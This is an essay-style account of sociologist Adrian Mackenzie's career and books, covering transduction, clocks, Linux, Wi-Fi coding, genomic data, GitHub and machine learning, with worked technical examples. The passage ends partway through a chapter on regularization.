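# Adrian Mackenzie: his career and his work on software, machine learning and platforms

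## Training, university posts and Transductions (2002)

Adrian Mackenzie is a sociologist of technology and a professor in the School of Sociology at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He studies how people work and live with sciences, media, devices and infrastructures, according to the notice for his public lecture *How to get off a platform* (2019). Most of his writing concerns software, wireless networks, machine learning and platforms, meaning the technical and commercial arrangements, such as Facebook or a smartphone system, on which other people's activity runs. He is not Donald MacKenzie, the Edinburgh sociologist of technology and finance. Inconsistent spellings in catalogues make the two easier to confuse. Lancaster University, where he worked before the ANU, spells his name "MacKenzie", and the ANU's own record of his book *1000 Platforms* (2025) has "Mckenzie".

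Mackenzie's work belongs mainly to two fields. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. An STS researcher might spend months in a laboratory to see how a doubtful measurement becomes an accepted fact. Software studies, a younger and narrower field, treats code and software as cultural and social objects as well as engineering. Mackenzie has written for the standard reference works of both fields. Lancaster University's *Professor Adrian MacKenzie* page lists two entries in *Software Studies: A Lexicon* (2008) and a chapter, written with Maureen McNeil and three others, in the 2017 edition of *The Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*.

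### Education and posts

Mackenzie has degrees in science and philosophy, a PhD in philosophy from Sydney University, and has worked professionally as a software developer, according to the author note for his second book, *Cutting Code* (2006), which appears online as uculture.fr's *Biographie d'Adrian Mackenzie*. This background is unusual for a sociologist and probably helps explain why his first book moves between French philosophy and the workings of clocks, weapons and computer games.

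In April 2003, when the critic Jane Goodall reviewed that book in *Thinking the body aloud*, Mackenzie was Researcher in Information Cultures in Lancaster's Department of Computing. His papers from those years include several with the software engineer Ian Sommerville on how groups reach hard decisions. By 2006 he was a lecturer in Lancaster's Institute for Cultural Research, the post listed with the paperback reissue of Mackenzie's *Transductions* (2006). An undated biography, Constant's *Adrian Mackenzie*, places him at Lancaster's genomics centre, CESAGEN, where he worked after *Cutting Code*. 49th Shelf's *About Adrian Mackenzie* gives his later title as Professor of Technological Cultures in the Department of Sociology. He held that chair while working on *Machine Learners* (2017), and according to Monoskop's *Adrian Mackenzie* he was also co-director of the university's Centre for Science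 Studies. By February 2019 he was a professor at the ANU, and the ANU School of Sociology's *Academic staff* still listed him as one in May 2026.

CESAGEN was the Centre for Economic and Social Aspects of Genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA. It was founded in 2002, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Maureen McNeil* page, and was one of the centres of the Economic and Social Research Council, the British public funder of social science. Its researchers interpreted their brief broadly. Lancaster credits the centre with outputs that include Mackenzie's chapter on machine learning in genomics and an article on designing prototypes with vulnerable communities. The Centre for Science Studies was the university's meeting point for STS. The two centres overlapped a good deal, and Lancaster filed Mackenzie's chapter *Set* (2012) under both, as well as under its Centre for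 Mobilities Research.

On his Lancaster University page, Mackenzie described an interest in "the lives of data", especially in databases, and in how data was changing the work of programmers and life scientists. He helped supervise doctoral students there who worked on subjects including photo sharing, online journalism in Taiwan and mobile phone repair in Uganda.

He has also edited for several journals. According to the activities section of Lancaster University's *Professor Adrian MacKenzie* page, he began editorial work for *Computational Culture* in 2011, guest-edited at *The Fibreculture Journal* in November 2011, and did editorial work for *Theory, Culture and Society* from 2012 to 2015. He joined *Big Data & Society* in October 2013, some months before it opened to authors. *Big Data & Society now open for submissions*, the launch notice posted by Carrigan (2014), lists Evelyn Ruppert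 of Goldsmiths as editor and Mackenzie as one of seven co-editors. The journal now lists him as a co-editor emeritus.

### Simondon's concept of transduction

*Transductions: Bodies and Machines at Speed* takes its title from Gilbert Simondon, a mid-twentieth-century French philosopher who asked how individual things, living and technical, come into being. To an engineer, a transducer is a device, such as a microphone, that converts one form of energy into another. Simondon's meaning is different and is easiest to explain with a growing crystal.

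When hot water saturated with alum cools slowly, it can hold more alum than it could dissolve at the lower temperature, and the surplus stays dissolved. Physicists call this state metastable because it lasts while nothing disturbs it but stores energy that a small disturbance can release. If a tiny crystal of alum, called a seed, is added, particles from the solution settle on its faces in the same regular pattern as the particles already there. Each new layer then serves as the pattern for the next, and the crystal grows until the surplus runs out.

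The seed gave the crystal a pattern and a place to start, but almost none of its material. The material and stored energy came from the solution, which would have stayed as it was without the seed, perhaps for days. Neither contained the large crystal in advance. Simondon adds that the process produced the large crystal, the depleted solution around it and the boundary between them together. He calls this kind of process transduction: things take shape through the relation between them, and each step sets up the next.

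A crystal grows only at its surface and eventually stops growing. Simondon thought living things differ because they keep reorganising themselves internally and never fully use up their potential for change. Technical objects are a harder case, since people make them on purpose, and a designer's plan looks much like a cause that exists before the object does.

The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2012), in *Tech-TOC*, explains how Simondon dealt with them. He distinguished technical elements (the stone head of an axe), technical individuals (the whole axe, with its head, binding and shaft) and technical ensembles (the tools, materials and toolmaker that together produce axes). Elements can move from one object to another, so an axe head may suggest an arrowhead. Conflict between the demands on an object drives change. Burning fuel heats an engine, for example, and the clumsy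 early solution was to add a separate system of pump, radiator and tubes to carry water around it. In an air-cooled engine, which cools itself by running, ribs on the outside of the cylinder head shed the heat and also stiffen the metal against repeated explosions. Simondon called this gradual merging of separate solutions into one "concretization".

Hayles takes from Mackenzie the idea that technical individuals are "meta-stabilities", provisional solutions that contain unresolved tensions. A transistor moved from a computer to a radio has to meet new demands, and the solutions may in turn change computers. The comparison with the crystal therefore holds for how structure spreads but not for how the process ends, because an alum solution runs out of surplus while a technical object acquires new problems. Hayles disagrees with Simondon on one point. He distinguished technical objects, which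 always belong to larger networks, from mere tools, but she cannot think of a tool so humble that it has no such network.

### Against society or technology as the cause

Mackenzie argues against two ways of explaining technical change. The first treats technology as the cause. Its proponents, whether they welcome the change or dread it, describe machines as arriving from outside and forcing society to adapt. The second treats society as the cause and machines as passive material that groups shape to suit their interests. Both assume that technology and society are already formed before one acts on the other. If technical change works by transduction, this assumption is wrong, because bodies, habits, institutions and devices take their present form during the process that is supposed to connect them.

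Mackenzie's opening chapter is about the body, and Kim Toffoletti's favourable review, *Is Physiognomy Humorous?*, shows how much it owes to the feminist philosopher Judith Butler. Butler argued that a body's materiality takes shape through repeated acts, which are never exact copies of one another, and is not a fixed natural fact beneath culture. Mackenzie extends this to technology. He argues that living bodies take shape partly through repeated dealings with devices, so being embodied is already technical. Toffoletti contrasts this view with that of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who saw media as extensions of the human senses. An extension presupposes a complete body to attach to, and Mackenzie denies that such a body ever existed.

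The argument also changes what a researcher should look at, because the interesting question becomes why certain objects solidify at all when others don't. In a 2003 paper that Berneval's *Transduction and Assemblages* quotes, Mackenzie complained that accounts of technological change nearly always present it as new objects, "rather than practices, arrangements and ensembles". An ensemble, for him, is a collection whose members matter through their relations.

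Mackenzie claims that societies and machines become separate things only in the process of influencing each other. I think a sceptic could fairly object to looser statements of this view that historians already know the two influence each other, and need no philosophy of crystals to say so. Mackenzie's stronger claim is hard to believe of society as a whole, since there were societies before there were pendulum clocks. But he writes, in a phrase Toffoletti quotes, of "that zone of our collective which is actively engaged" in technical mediations. The claim is much more plausible when confined to that zone, and it needs testing on cases. Toffoletti notes that Mackenzie himself cites Donna Haraway, Bruno Latour and Martin Heidegger as predecessors on the middle ground between hope and dread. His own contribution is the use of transduction to work out the cases.

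### From the pendulum to the caesium clock

The book's third chapter pairs the pendulum clock with GPS, the satellite positioning system. Mackenzie had written about clocks the year before in *The technicity of time* (2001). He argued that social theorists had treated clocks as symbols either of social order or of the threat that technology poses to living thought. The historian E. P. Thompson gave a famous version of the first view when he tied clock time to factory discipline. Mackenzie proposed studying the "technicity" of clocktime instead, a term from Simondon that draws attention to how a technical thing comes to be.

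Every clock needs something that repeats and something that counts the repetitions. For small swings, the time a pendulum takes to go out and back is very nearly

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum about 25 centimetres long takes one second. The width of the swing does not appear in the formula, and this is why a pendulum can keep time even as its swing dies down. By the traditional story, which Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel retell in *Physical time*, Galileo noticed the regularity by timing a swinging lamp against his own pulse. He needed a clock to find out that he had one, and the nearest was his body.

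However, length and gravity do appear in the formula. A pendulum's metal rod grows longer in warm weather, which makes the clock lose time. The clock also loses time when it is moved towards the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. A caesium clock avoids both problems by using atoms to regulate its frequency. An electronic oscillator produces microwaves and directs them at caesium atoms, which switch between two energy states only if the frequency is almost exactly right. A detector measures how many atoms have switched. If the number falls, a circuit adjusts the oscillator back towards the frequency that switches the most atoms, and a counter marks one second after every 9,192,631,770 cycles. That count has been the international definition of the second since 1967.

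The number is partly a fact of nature, but physicists chose it so that the atomic second would match the second astronomers had already derived from the Earth's motion round the Sun. If the older second had been a little longer, the count for the same atoms would have been higher.

GPS uses such clocks to determine location. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock puts the distance out by 300 metres. A United States military programme keeps the satellites running.

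Mackenzie had this sort of linkage in mind when he described clocktime as a new capacity to join geographical, economic, technical and political realities. A purely social explanation cannot easily account for the caesium atom, whose frequency does not depend on what anyone wants. But the atom does not explain why anyone needed such a precise second, or why it had to agree with the astronomers' second. The case supports the argument against a single cause, but it is weaker evidence that a historian who traced several interacting causes would miss anything.

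Mackenzie added that some metastability always remains, however precise clocks become. Leap seconds illustrate this. Atomic clocks are steadier than the Earth's rotation, and their precision made the drift between the two measurable but did not remove it. Since 1972, timekeepers have occasionally added a second to bring them back together.

### *Ping Body* and an objection

The chapter that drew the most comment concerns *Ping Body*, a 1996 performance by the Australian artist Stelarc. "Ping" measures how long a message takes to cross the internet and return. Stelarc wired his body to the network so that these delays triggered involuntary movements. Mackenzie used the piece to argue against Paul Virilio, the French theorist of speed, who held that electronic communication abolishes delay and leaves people unable to respond to what reaches them. Mackenzie pointed out that even a fast network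 takes time, and that in *Ping Body* the delay is visible in the jerking of an arm or a leg. He called this experience of delay "transindividual", meaning that it arises in a relation to others and does not belong to a ready-made subject. Toffoletti thought this case brought together the book's concerns with bodies, speed and time better than any other.

Goodall, who writes on performance and is not the primatologist, thought Mackenzie had misread Stelarc. Stelarc had been saying for some twenty years that the body was obsolete. Goodall argued that Mackenzie took this phrase as a summary of the artist's aims and so felt obliged to defend the body, with long digressions on Heidegger and Virilio. In her view, Stelarc's commentary was itself a deliberately provocative performance and never became a doctrine. Mackenzie appears not to have replied in print.

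Goodall seems to be right about the slogan, but her point weakens the chapter only as an account of Stelarc. Mackenzie's argument about delay depends on what the wires did to Stelarc's muscles, and it would stand if the artist had said nothing. It also answers a view that Virilio did hold, that speed displaced the human subject. Goodall had a broader complaint as well. Writing in the spring of the Iraq war, she had lost patience with abstract debates about technology when the technological question for many people was whether the water supply would come back on. That criticism fits the pages on Heidegger and Virilio better than those on clocks.

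## Research on software, wireless networks and shared code at Lancaster

At Lancaster, Mackenzie turned from clocks and performances to software, which is harder to treat as a cultural object because most people never see it. In *The Performativity of Code* (2005), he asked what gives the core of the Linux operating system its power to do things.

### How code does things

The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it carries out an act. For example, a registrar who says "I pronounce you married" at a wedding marries the couple. The words have this effect only in a setting that authorises them, so an actor who says them on stage does not marry anyone.

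A computer executes code regardless of who wrote it, but execution is only part of what a program like Linux does. Its core, the kernel, divides processor time, memory and access to devices among the other programs on a machine. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the first version in 1991 and soon let anyone copy and change it. Mackenzie followed the kernel through its versions, clones, reconfigurations and distributions, which combine it with other software so that people can install it.

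An improvement to the Linux kernel runs the same on a programmer's laptop as it does in an official release, but it becomes part of Linux only if the kernel's maintainers check it and pass it to Torvalds for the next release. Distributors then carry it to millions of machines. Mackenzie called the settings that make this kind of difference "authorizing contexts". He concluded that the force of an object like Linux is less a formal property of the code than a "stabilized nexus of diverse social practices, rules and personae". He also wanted to extend the idea of performativity, which usually concerns meaning, to things that matter mainly because they circulate.

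This seems right about how widely code spreads and who comes to rely on it. It is less convincing about whether code works, because a kernel with a serious error will crash no matter how many maintainers approved it.

### *Cutting Code* (2006)

Mackenzie's second book applied the approach to more cases. The publisher's description on Monoskop lists Java, Linux, the programming method Extreme Programming, and DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Harle's review, *Cutting Code*, quotes the book's definition of code as "a multivalent index of the relations running among different classes of entity". Mackenzie called these classes originators, prototypes and recipients, and they could include organisations, places, devices and habits as well as people.

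This vocabulary matches the anthropologist Alfred Gell's theory of art. An index is a sign that points to its cause, as smoke points to fire. A portrait points to the painter (its originator) and the sitter (its prototype), and its viewers are its recipients. The Linux kernel similarly points to its contributors and to Unix, the older system it imitates, and its recipients are the people and machines that run it. The roles can change, since a user who sends in a correction becomes an originator. The definition is very broad, though, and would also fit a recipe or a tax form, which don't run as software does.

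The definition goes with a claim about agency. Helmond explains this claim in *Cutting Code. Software And Sociality* by contrasting Mackenzie with the media theorist Lev Manovich, who described software through operations such as sorting, comparing and copying data. Mackenzie objected that this separates software from the practices around it, and instead described software as "permutable distributions of agency" among people, machines and symbolic environments. This means that who or what determines an outcome varies from one arrangement to another, and code is part of the arrangement.

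DeCSS shows what the formal description leaves out. Film studios encrypted DVDs and gave the makers of licensed players secret keys to unlock them. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a short program that unlocked the discs without a licence. The studios sued American websites that published it. Programmers responded by printing the code on T-shirts and rewriting it as a poem to argue that code is speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the code was speech but upheld a ban on publishing it because of what it does when someone runs it.

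DeCSS performs much the same operations on data as a licensed player. The difference that mattered in court was authorisation, which a list of operations does not contain. The case also depended on the distinction between "expression and execution", the terms in the title of Mackenzie's second chapter. The same code can be printed on a T-shirt or stored on a hard disk, and the judges had to decide which recipient mattered, a person reading it or a computer running it.

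In 2004 Mackenzie published *From Cards to Code*, about how Extreme Programming, a method for small teams, makes programming a collective practice. A customer writes each requested feature on a card. Two programmers sit at one computer and write a small test that the unfinished program fails, then just enough code to pass it. Before adding their work to the shared program, they run all the team's tests, and if any test fails, they return to their code.

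Suppose one of these tests requires that an invoice total never be negative. A year later, the programmers who wrote it have left, and another pair changes the discount rules. The test fails, and they have to stop. The departed programmers, the machine that ran the test and the team's rule about failures all contributed to this. If any one of them had been missing, the faulty discount would have gone through. A reader who takes agency to mean intention can fairly object to the word, since a test intends nothing, but the objection doesn't affect the description of how the outcome came about.

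Reviewers liked the book. Helmond welcomed it as a contribution to software studies and named no faults. *Cutting Code. Software and Sociality* (Bauer, 2007) reviewed it for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*. Harle called the book rigorous and penetrating, and his only caveat was that Mackenzie wrote mainly for specialists in social and cultural studies. He also compared software to the clock and electricity, which "dramatically and permanently changed how we live". This is an odd compliment, because Mackenzie had spent much of his first book arguing against the idea that machines arrive from outside and change society.

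### Wi-Fi and William James

*Wirelessness* (2010) is about the experience of "being connected to objects and infrastructures without knowing exactly how or where", according to the publisher's description on Monoskop. Mackenzie took his theory of experience from the American philosopher William James.

Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience. David Hume thought that experience delivered separate impressions and the mind connected them out of habit. James's radical empiricism holds that people experience the connections as well. He thought people directly feel the relations named by words like "with", "near", "from" and "my", and he ranked these relations by intimacy, placing "with" near the bottom and "my" at the top. His rule was that a philosophy should include everything that people directly experience, including relations, and nothing else.

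James's own example was Memorial Hall at Harvard, ten minutes' walk from his library. He asked what makes the image in his head knowledge of that building. He answered that he could walk there, and that each stage of the walk would lead into the next until he stood in front of it. In an article for *The Fibreculture Journal* that preceded the book, Mackenzie imagined James with a laptop, trying to find a network. A list of nearby hotspots includes hotels, cafés and a UPS shop. James retypes an old password, pays by card, or connects to a neighbour's open network with guilty pleasure and hopes that nobody notices.

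Mackenzie was interested in something between the range of a neighbour's router, which a study of devices could map, and how many people connect to it and why, which a survey of users could find out. The neighbour's network is near and works but belongs to someone else, and he argued that Wi-Fi makes "near" and "my" easy to confuse. He cited the conviction of a teenager in Singapore as one sign of the resulting uncertainty about where a network ends. He also thought that a street full of available networks feels different even to someone who joins none of them. A good interviewer could probably find out some of this by asking, so a relation that no user notices is a harder test of the approach.

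### An error-correcting code, step by step

The book's chapter on wireless chips contains one. In *Intensive movement in wireless digital signal processing* (2009), Mackenzie had called the chips' signal processing a "worst-case scenario" for social research on software because it is so complicated. Radio signals bounce off walls and collide with one another, so some of the bits (the 0s and 1s of a message) arrive wrong. Wireless systems deal with this partly through convolutional coding, which mixes each bit with the bits before it.

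In a small version of such a code, the transmitter sends two bits for every bit of the message. The first is 1 if the current bit and the two before it contain an odd number of 1s. The second is 1 if the current bit differs from the one two places back. The transmitter acts as if two 0s came before the message, and adds two 0s at the end. The table shows the message 1011, with one error in transmission.

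| Bit | Two bits before it | Pair sent | Pair received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 00 | **10** |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 0 (added) | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 0 (added) | 10 | 11 | 11 |

No possible message would have produced this sequence, but the receiver does not know which bit is wrong. It uses a procedure that Andrew Viterbi published in 1967, which treats every possible message as a route through a network. At each step, a route is at one of four points, determined by its last two bits. For each route, the receiver counts the mismatches between the bits that would have been sent and the bits that arrived. When two routes meet at a point, whatever follows will be the same for both, so the receiver can safely drop the one with more mismatches. It never has to keep more than four routes, however long the message is.

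At the end, the route for 1011 has one mismatch. Any other message would have produced a sequence that differs from the transmitted one in at least five places, so its route has at least four mismatches. The receiver therefore chooses 1011, which corrects the error. Wi-Fi chips commonly use a larger code of the same kind that combines each bit with the six before it.

Mackenzie pointed out that each pair of bits now expresses a relation between what came before and what comes next, so a network of relations sits inside every link of the wireless network. He traced the mathematics to wartime and Cold War research on moving people and goods, and his article calls the decoding a version of the travelling salesman problem. The comparison is wrong because the salesman has to visit every city. Decoding only requires finding the best single route, which is a much easier task and takes little enough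 computation for a phone to do it.

It is not obvious how any of this counts as experience. Mackenzie answered that people sense it faintly, as "slight differences in availability, celerity, clarity, and responsiveness". He also wrote that algorithms and chips "perceive" cities as full of movements and obstacles. *Into more-than-human worlds*, a review for *Computational Culture*, a journal for which Mackenzie did editorial work, raises the question of whether our vague sense of a signal is a version of the chip's own, and points out that the book gives no definite answer. This is a problem under James's rule that only experienced relations count, because somebody or something must then experience the relation between two coded bits. A chip registers mismatches, but there is little reason to think that it feels them. It is safer to claim that people feel the effects, such as a page that stalls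 when someone closes a door, and most of the book needs no stronger claim.

The approach did help Mackenzie explain failures. In Taipei, people largely ignored a government-backed network's uniform grid of hotspots and kept getting online in informal ways. He found some African cities "overconnected", with overlapping state schemes, local companies, mobile networks and satellite links, and people there adapted antennas and routers for uses the planners had not foreseen. He argued that development projects tended to treat each new place as confirmation that connection is good, while local users were still working out what they could do with it.

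Parikka (2011), in *Wirelessness*, thought the book captured something essential about a subject that cultural analysts had neglected. *Into more-than-human worlds* also praises the book, and says part of its beauty is that one can't always tell whether wireless networks or James's philosophy comes first. A less sympathetic reader could take this as a sign that the cases were never likely to challenge the theory.

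### DNA sequences as data

With Ruth McNally, a colleague at Lancaster's genomics centre, Mackenzie turned from studying code to studying the data it processes. According to the project page *Data topography of NGS genomes*, many people were writing about "big data", but few had studied it as a material and social process. Next-generation sequencing (NGS) uses machines that read very large numbers of DNA fragments at once.

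McNally, Mackenzie and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the 'Intensive' in 'Data Intensive Research'*, asked what makes data-intensive research intensive, apart from the amount of data. They borrowed a distinction from physics between extensive properties such as volume, which add up when quantities are combined, and intensive properties such as temperature, which do not. They compared DNA sequencing with networks of environmental sensors. Their material came from two workshops in Edinburgh, with specialists from Britain and the United States, and a focus group of biologists and environmental scientists at Lancaster. Their main method was to have participants write together on published graphs of data growth.

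The participants repeatedly pointed out costs that the graphs left out. When shown the falling price of sequencing, for example, they mentioned the cost of the people who analyse the results. One said that sequencing had become so cheap that making new data cost less than downloading someone else's. The best example was eBird, a project that collects sightings from volunteer birdwatchers. It attracted few volunteers until 2005, when its organisers redesigned it to be useful to birdwatchers themselves. A participant said that it then collected more data in one day than in the whole of 2004. McNally and colleagues concluded that jumps in the quantity of data follow from changes in how people, instruments and institutions fit together. They acknowledged that the study was small and that they had no simple answer to what the "temperature" of a data flow would be.

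The next study, *Post-archival genomics and the bulk logistics of DNA sequences* (2015), was much larger. Mackenzie, McNally, Richard Mills and Stuart Sharples examined the Sequence Read Archive, a public store of sequencing data that institutions in the United States, Europe and Japan run jointly. They wanted to know how sequences move through the archive and what this reveals about genomics. They interviewed its staff and also treated the database itself as an "informant", writing programs to query it automatically and comparing the answers.

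The partners are supposed to hold the same data, but the team found only 14,448 of the 42,348 listed studies, about a third, in both the American and the European catalogues. About 78 per cent of studies had no description of what they were about. The meaning of "run" had also become unstable. A run was supposed to be the output of one use of a sequencing machine, but a database administrator defined it as a set of data that is easy to process together. Mackenzie and colleagues called this state "post-archival". In their view, the archive serves less as a place where people come to read data than as a way to move data, which can be done without anyone examining it.

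The missing descriptions support that comparison well, but the mismatch between catalogues is weaker evidence. The programs requested one catalogue number after another from the European site until it returned nothing, so a gap in the numbering could have ended a search too soon. The team also accepted that the sequences themselves may have been fully shared. Their remark that local groups of researchers "effectively inhabit different worlds" therefore goes beyond the data.

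### GitHub

Mackenzie, Mills and Sharples also studied GitHub, a commercial site where programmers store and share code, with Andrew Goffey and Matthew Fuller. Fuller had edited the lexicon of software studies to which Mackenzie contributed. GitHub runs on Git, a system that records every change to a set of files so that many people can work on them at once. Torvalds wrote Git in 2005 to manage the Linux kernel.

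Programmers "fork" a project when they copy it and develop the copy separately. Forking had been close to taboo in free software because it could split a community and waste its effort, but GitHub let programmers do it by clicking a button. In their chapter for the collection *Memory in Motion*, Fuller, Goffey and colleagues asked what happens to an archive, and to the people around it, when copying becomes the normal way to work. They drew on GitHub's public record of activity, archived since 2011, which held hundreds of millions of events of 18 types. They combined statistical analysis with a history of older code stores and programmers' own accounts.

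Projects varied in almost every way the team could measure, but the largest were backed by organisations, which the team summed up as "organizations organize Git". This fits Mackenzie's argument about Linux. Code is free to copy, but people still need a reason to trust one copy over another. One programmer complained of finding seventy versions of the same code, with no clear sign of which had fixed a particular bug. The team concluded that GitHub is an archive in which storage has become a means of production, because programmers make new software by varying the code already stored there.

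They also found that much of the code had no licence, and took this as a sign of a "post-FLOSS" period (FLOSS is free and open-source software), in which programmers care less about the old licensing arguments. They admitted that they could not verify what this meant for programming work. Unlicensed code normally stays under copyright, so indifference to licences does not put it in common ownership. The event records were also limited, because GitHub had chosen the 18 event types, which did little to show which events mattered, and because many teams did their real work in private and published only the tidy result.

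## Machine Learners (2017): machine learning studied as a practice

By 2015 Mackenzie had turned from studying how people store and copy data to studying how they make predictions from it. Machine learning means programming computers to learn from data instead of writing out every rule. In *The production of prediction*, Mackenzie (2015) asked how the same few techniques could be expected to predict what matters, or what people want, in settings as different as medicine, shopping and fraud detection.

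Mackenzie took his main example from the film *Her* (2013), in which a writer, Theodore, becomes attached to an operating system, Samantha. Samantha goes through several thousand of Theodore's emails and picks out the few that need attention. Mackenzie thought such a system was far-fetched for the near future, but he pointed out that sorting email is a standard exercise in machine learning. He was more interested in how the sorting works than in Samantha's personality.

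Analysts can convert almost any record into a list of numbers, so emails, tissue scans and card payments can all go through the same techniques. They then search for a mathematical function that links the numbers to an outcome. They test the function on cases they left out of the search, because it can fit its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Mackenzie argued that these practices together let the techniques spread widely.

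He also saw how the techniques he examined might fail. They sort things into categories that have to stay the same, yet a successful prediction can alter what it predicts. For example, a travel site might decide that a customer might like Hong Kong and show adverts for airlines that fly there. If those airlines gain passengers and their rivals change their routes in response, the data behind the prediction goes out of date. "Variation fuels data mining, but change thwarts it," he wrote. This is true of a model that nobody updates, but companies can retrain their models, as Mackenzie acknowledged, so change often makes prediction more expensive rather than impossible.

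### How Mackenzie made the book

The book had the working title *Into the Data*, according to Monoskop, and Mackenzie spent more than three years collecting data for it. He read textbooks, manuals and tutorials, wrote code and tried the methods himself. He also used machine learning to analyse references to machine learning in the scientific literature. In the 2015 article he had drawn on a proposal by the anthropologist Christopher Kelty and the historian Hannah Landecker to treat a large scientific literature as an ethnographic informant. His own team treated a genomics database in much the same way.

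Martina Klausner, who reviewed the book for *Science & Technology Studies* in 2018, quotes its opening remark that "this book is not an ethnography, it has an ethnographic situation". Ethnographers usually spend months among the people they study. Mackenzie did not join a laboratory, but he had to pick up a community's habits much as a newcomer would, and his own learning became part of the evidence.

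This gave him good access to what practitioners teach one another. He probably learned less about deadlines, budgets and office arguments, which textbooks leave out. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl instead observed and interviewed researchers in computer vision laboratories to find out how they build such systems.

In Mackenzie's book, a machine learner can be a human, a machine or a relation between the two. Practitioners already call their algorithms "learners", and his wider use of the word is a reminder that students and programmers are learning too.

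Mackenzie took the term "archaeology" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the study of the rules and conditions that make a form of knowledge possible. A medical diagnosis, for example, depends on hospitals, case records and a qualified doctor as well as on the patient's symptoms. Someone writing an archaeology of a spam filter would ask who labelled the messages, how people measure the filter's errors and how many they accept.

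Diagram, another term from Foucault as Gilles Deleuze interpreted him, means an abstract pattern of operations that can work in many settings. A common example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching. Klumbytė (2026), in *Machine Learning and Its Operational Diagrams*, notes that the same arrangement can move to classrooms and hospitals. Machine learning also has such patterns. For example, drawing a line between two groups of points is the same operation whether the points represent tumours or emails.

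### Vectors, functions and a perceptron

*Machine Learners* (2017) has seven empirical chapters. In "Diagramming Machines", Mackenzie traces how methods move between fields and incorporate elements of one another. He describes a practice in which lines, numbers, symbols and images are "constantly connected, substituted, embedded, or created from existing diagrams". He concludes that critics should study these exchanges as well as "the algorithm".

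"Vectorization and Its Consequences" is about turning things into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each number is a coordinate, so each thing becomes a point in space. A conventional statistical model might have used ten variables, but a program that sorts email may give every word its own coordinate, about 10,000 in all. Adding another kind of data just means adding coordinates. Mackenzie had argued in 2015 that this helps explain why organisations feel such pressure to combine all their data. Cheap storage and advertising profits must explain some of it too.

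"Machines Finding Functions" is about finding a rule that assigns an answer to each point. The perceptron, one of the oldest learning machines, is small enough to work through by hand. It drew on a mathematical model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, as an essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) explains.

Suppose someone counts how often "free" and "meeting" appear in two emails. A spam message contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, which gives the vector (2, 1). An ordinary message has the counts the other way round, (1, 2). The perceptron keeps a weight for each word and calculates

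score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where the x's are the counts and the w's are the weights. A score above zero means spam. If the perceptron misses a spam message, it adds that message's vector to its weights. If it wrongly marks an ordinary message as spam, it subtracts the vector.

| Weights | Message | Score | Result | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1), spam | 0 | Wrong, so add | (2, 1) |
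| (2, 1) | (1, 2), ordinary | 4 | Wrong, so subtract | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 1), spam | 1 | Right | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 2), ordinary | −1 | Right | (1, −1) |

The perceptron has learned the function f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which classifies a message as spam if "free" appears in it more often than "meeting". On graph paper, the boundary is the diagonal line where the two counts are equal.

However, weights of (3, −2) would also have sorted both messages correctly, and the labelled messages give no way to tell which set of weights is right when the two classify a new message differently. For example, a message with three uses of "free" and four of "meeting" scores −1 with the weights (1, −1), which makes it ordinary, and 1 with (3, −2), which makes it spam.

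Mackenzie's approach covers the calculation, but also the person who chose those two words, the person who decided what counted as spam, and whoever judges from the errors that the line is good enough. It also covers the changes of form, from messages to a table, then to points, a line and a formula. An account of "the algorithm" alone would describe only the adding and subtracting, which is the same in every perceptron of this kind.

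Practitioners can replace the plain sum with a curve, or feed many such sums into further ones to make a neural network. Mackenzie wrote that the "whole claim that machines 'learn' rests on these diagrammatic substitutions". That seems too strong, because the perceptron above corrected its errors while its formula stayed the same, and most people would call that learning. The substitutions better explain how such a limited machine developed into much more capable ones.

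### Probability and patterns

Mackenzie called his next chapter "N = ∀X: Probabilization and the Taming of Machines". Statisticians use N for sample size, and ∀ is the logical symbol for "all", so the formula suggests having data on everything instead of a sample.

The naive Bayes classifier, one of the techniques in the 2015 article, shows how machine learning uses probability. Suppose "free" is ten times as common in spam as in other email, and so is "winner". The classifier multiplies the two figures and treats the pair as a hundred times as common in spam. This would be correct only if the words occurred independently of each other, and they don't. The classifier often sorts messages correctly anyway, but people can know this only by measuring its mistakes. The "taming" in Mackenzie's title fits this second use of probability, in which people apply statistics to their own machines' behaviour.

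More data does not remove the need for that. Pardo-Guerra makes a related argument in *Machine Demons* about the hope that machine learning will produce a predictive science of society. He thinks enthusiasts confuse Pierre-Simon Laplace's deterministic universe, where enough data and calculation would give precise predictions, with Auguste Comte's search for descriptive regularities in social life.

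"Patterns and Differences" examines the operation of dividing things into groups, which methods do in different ways. A decision tree splits the data with a series of tests. For the two emails above, it might test only whether "free" appears more than once, and would then mark the new message as spam. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Here it would draw the same diagonal line as the perceptron and let the message through. A pattern is therefore partly a product of the method, and describing it as "found in the data" leaves this out.

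### The genome and the people who model it

Mackenzie's main case is the genome, in the chapter "Regularizing and Materializing Objects". He had already written about machine learning in genomics in *Machine learning and genomic dimensionality* (2015). Here he asks what kind of object the genome becomes when researchers know it largely through databases and models.

Genomic data often has far more measurements than cases. One well-known dataset on childhood tumours gives activity levels for 2,308 genes but has only 63 samples to learn from. With so many genes to choose from, a model can easily find a combination that fits all 63 samples by accident. Regularization is the usual remedy. One common version looks for the weights that minimise

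prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₃₀₈|),

where each w is the weight on one gene. A larger λ makes it more costly to give a gene any weight. Many of the weights then fall to zero, and those genes drop out of the model.

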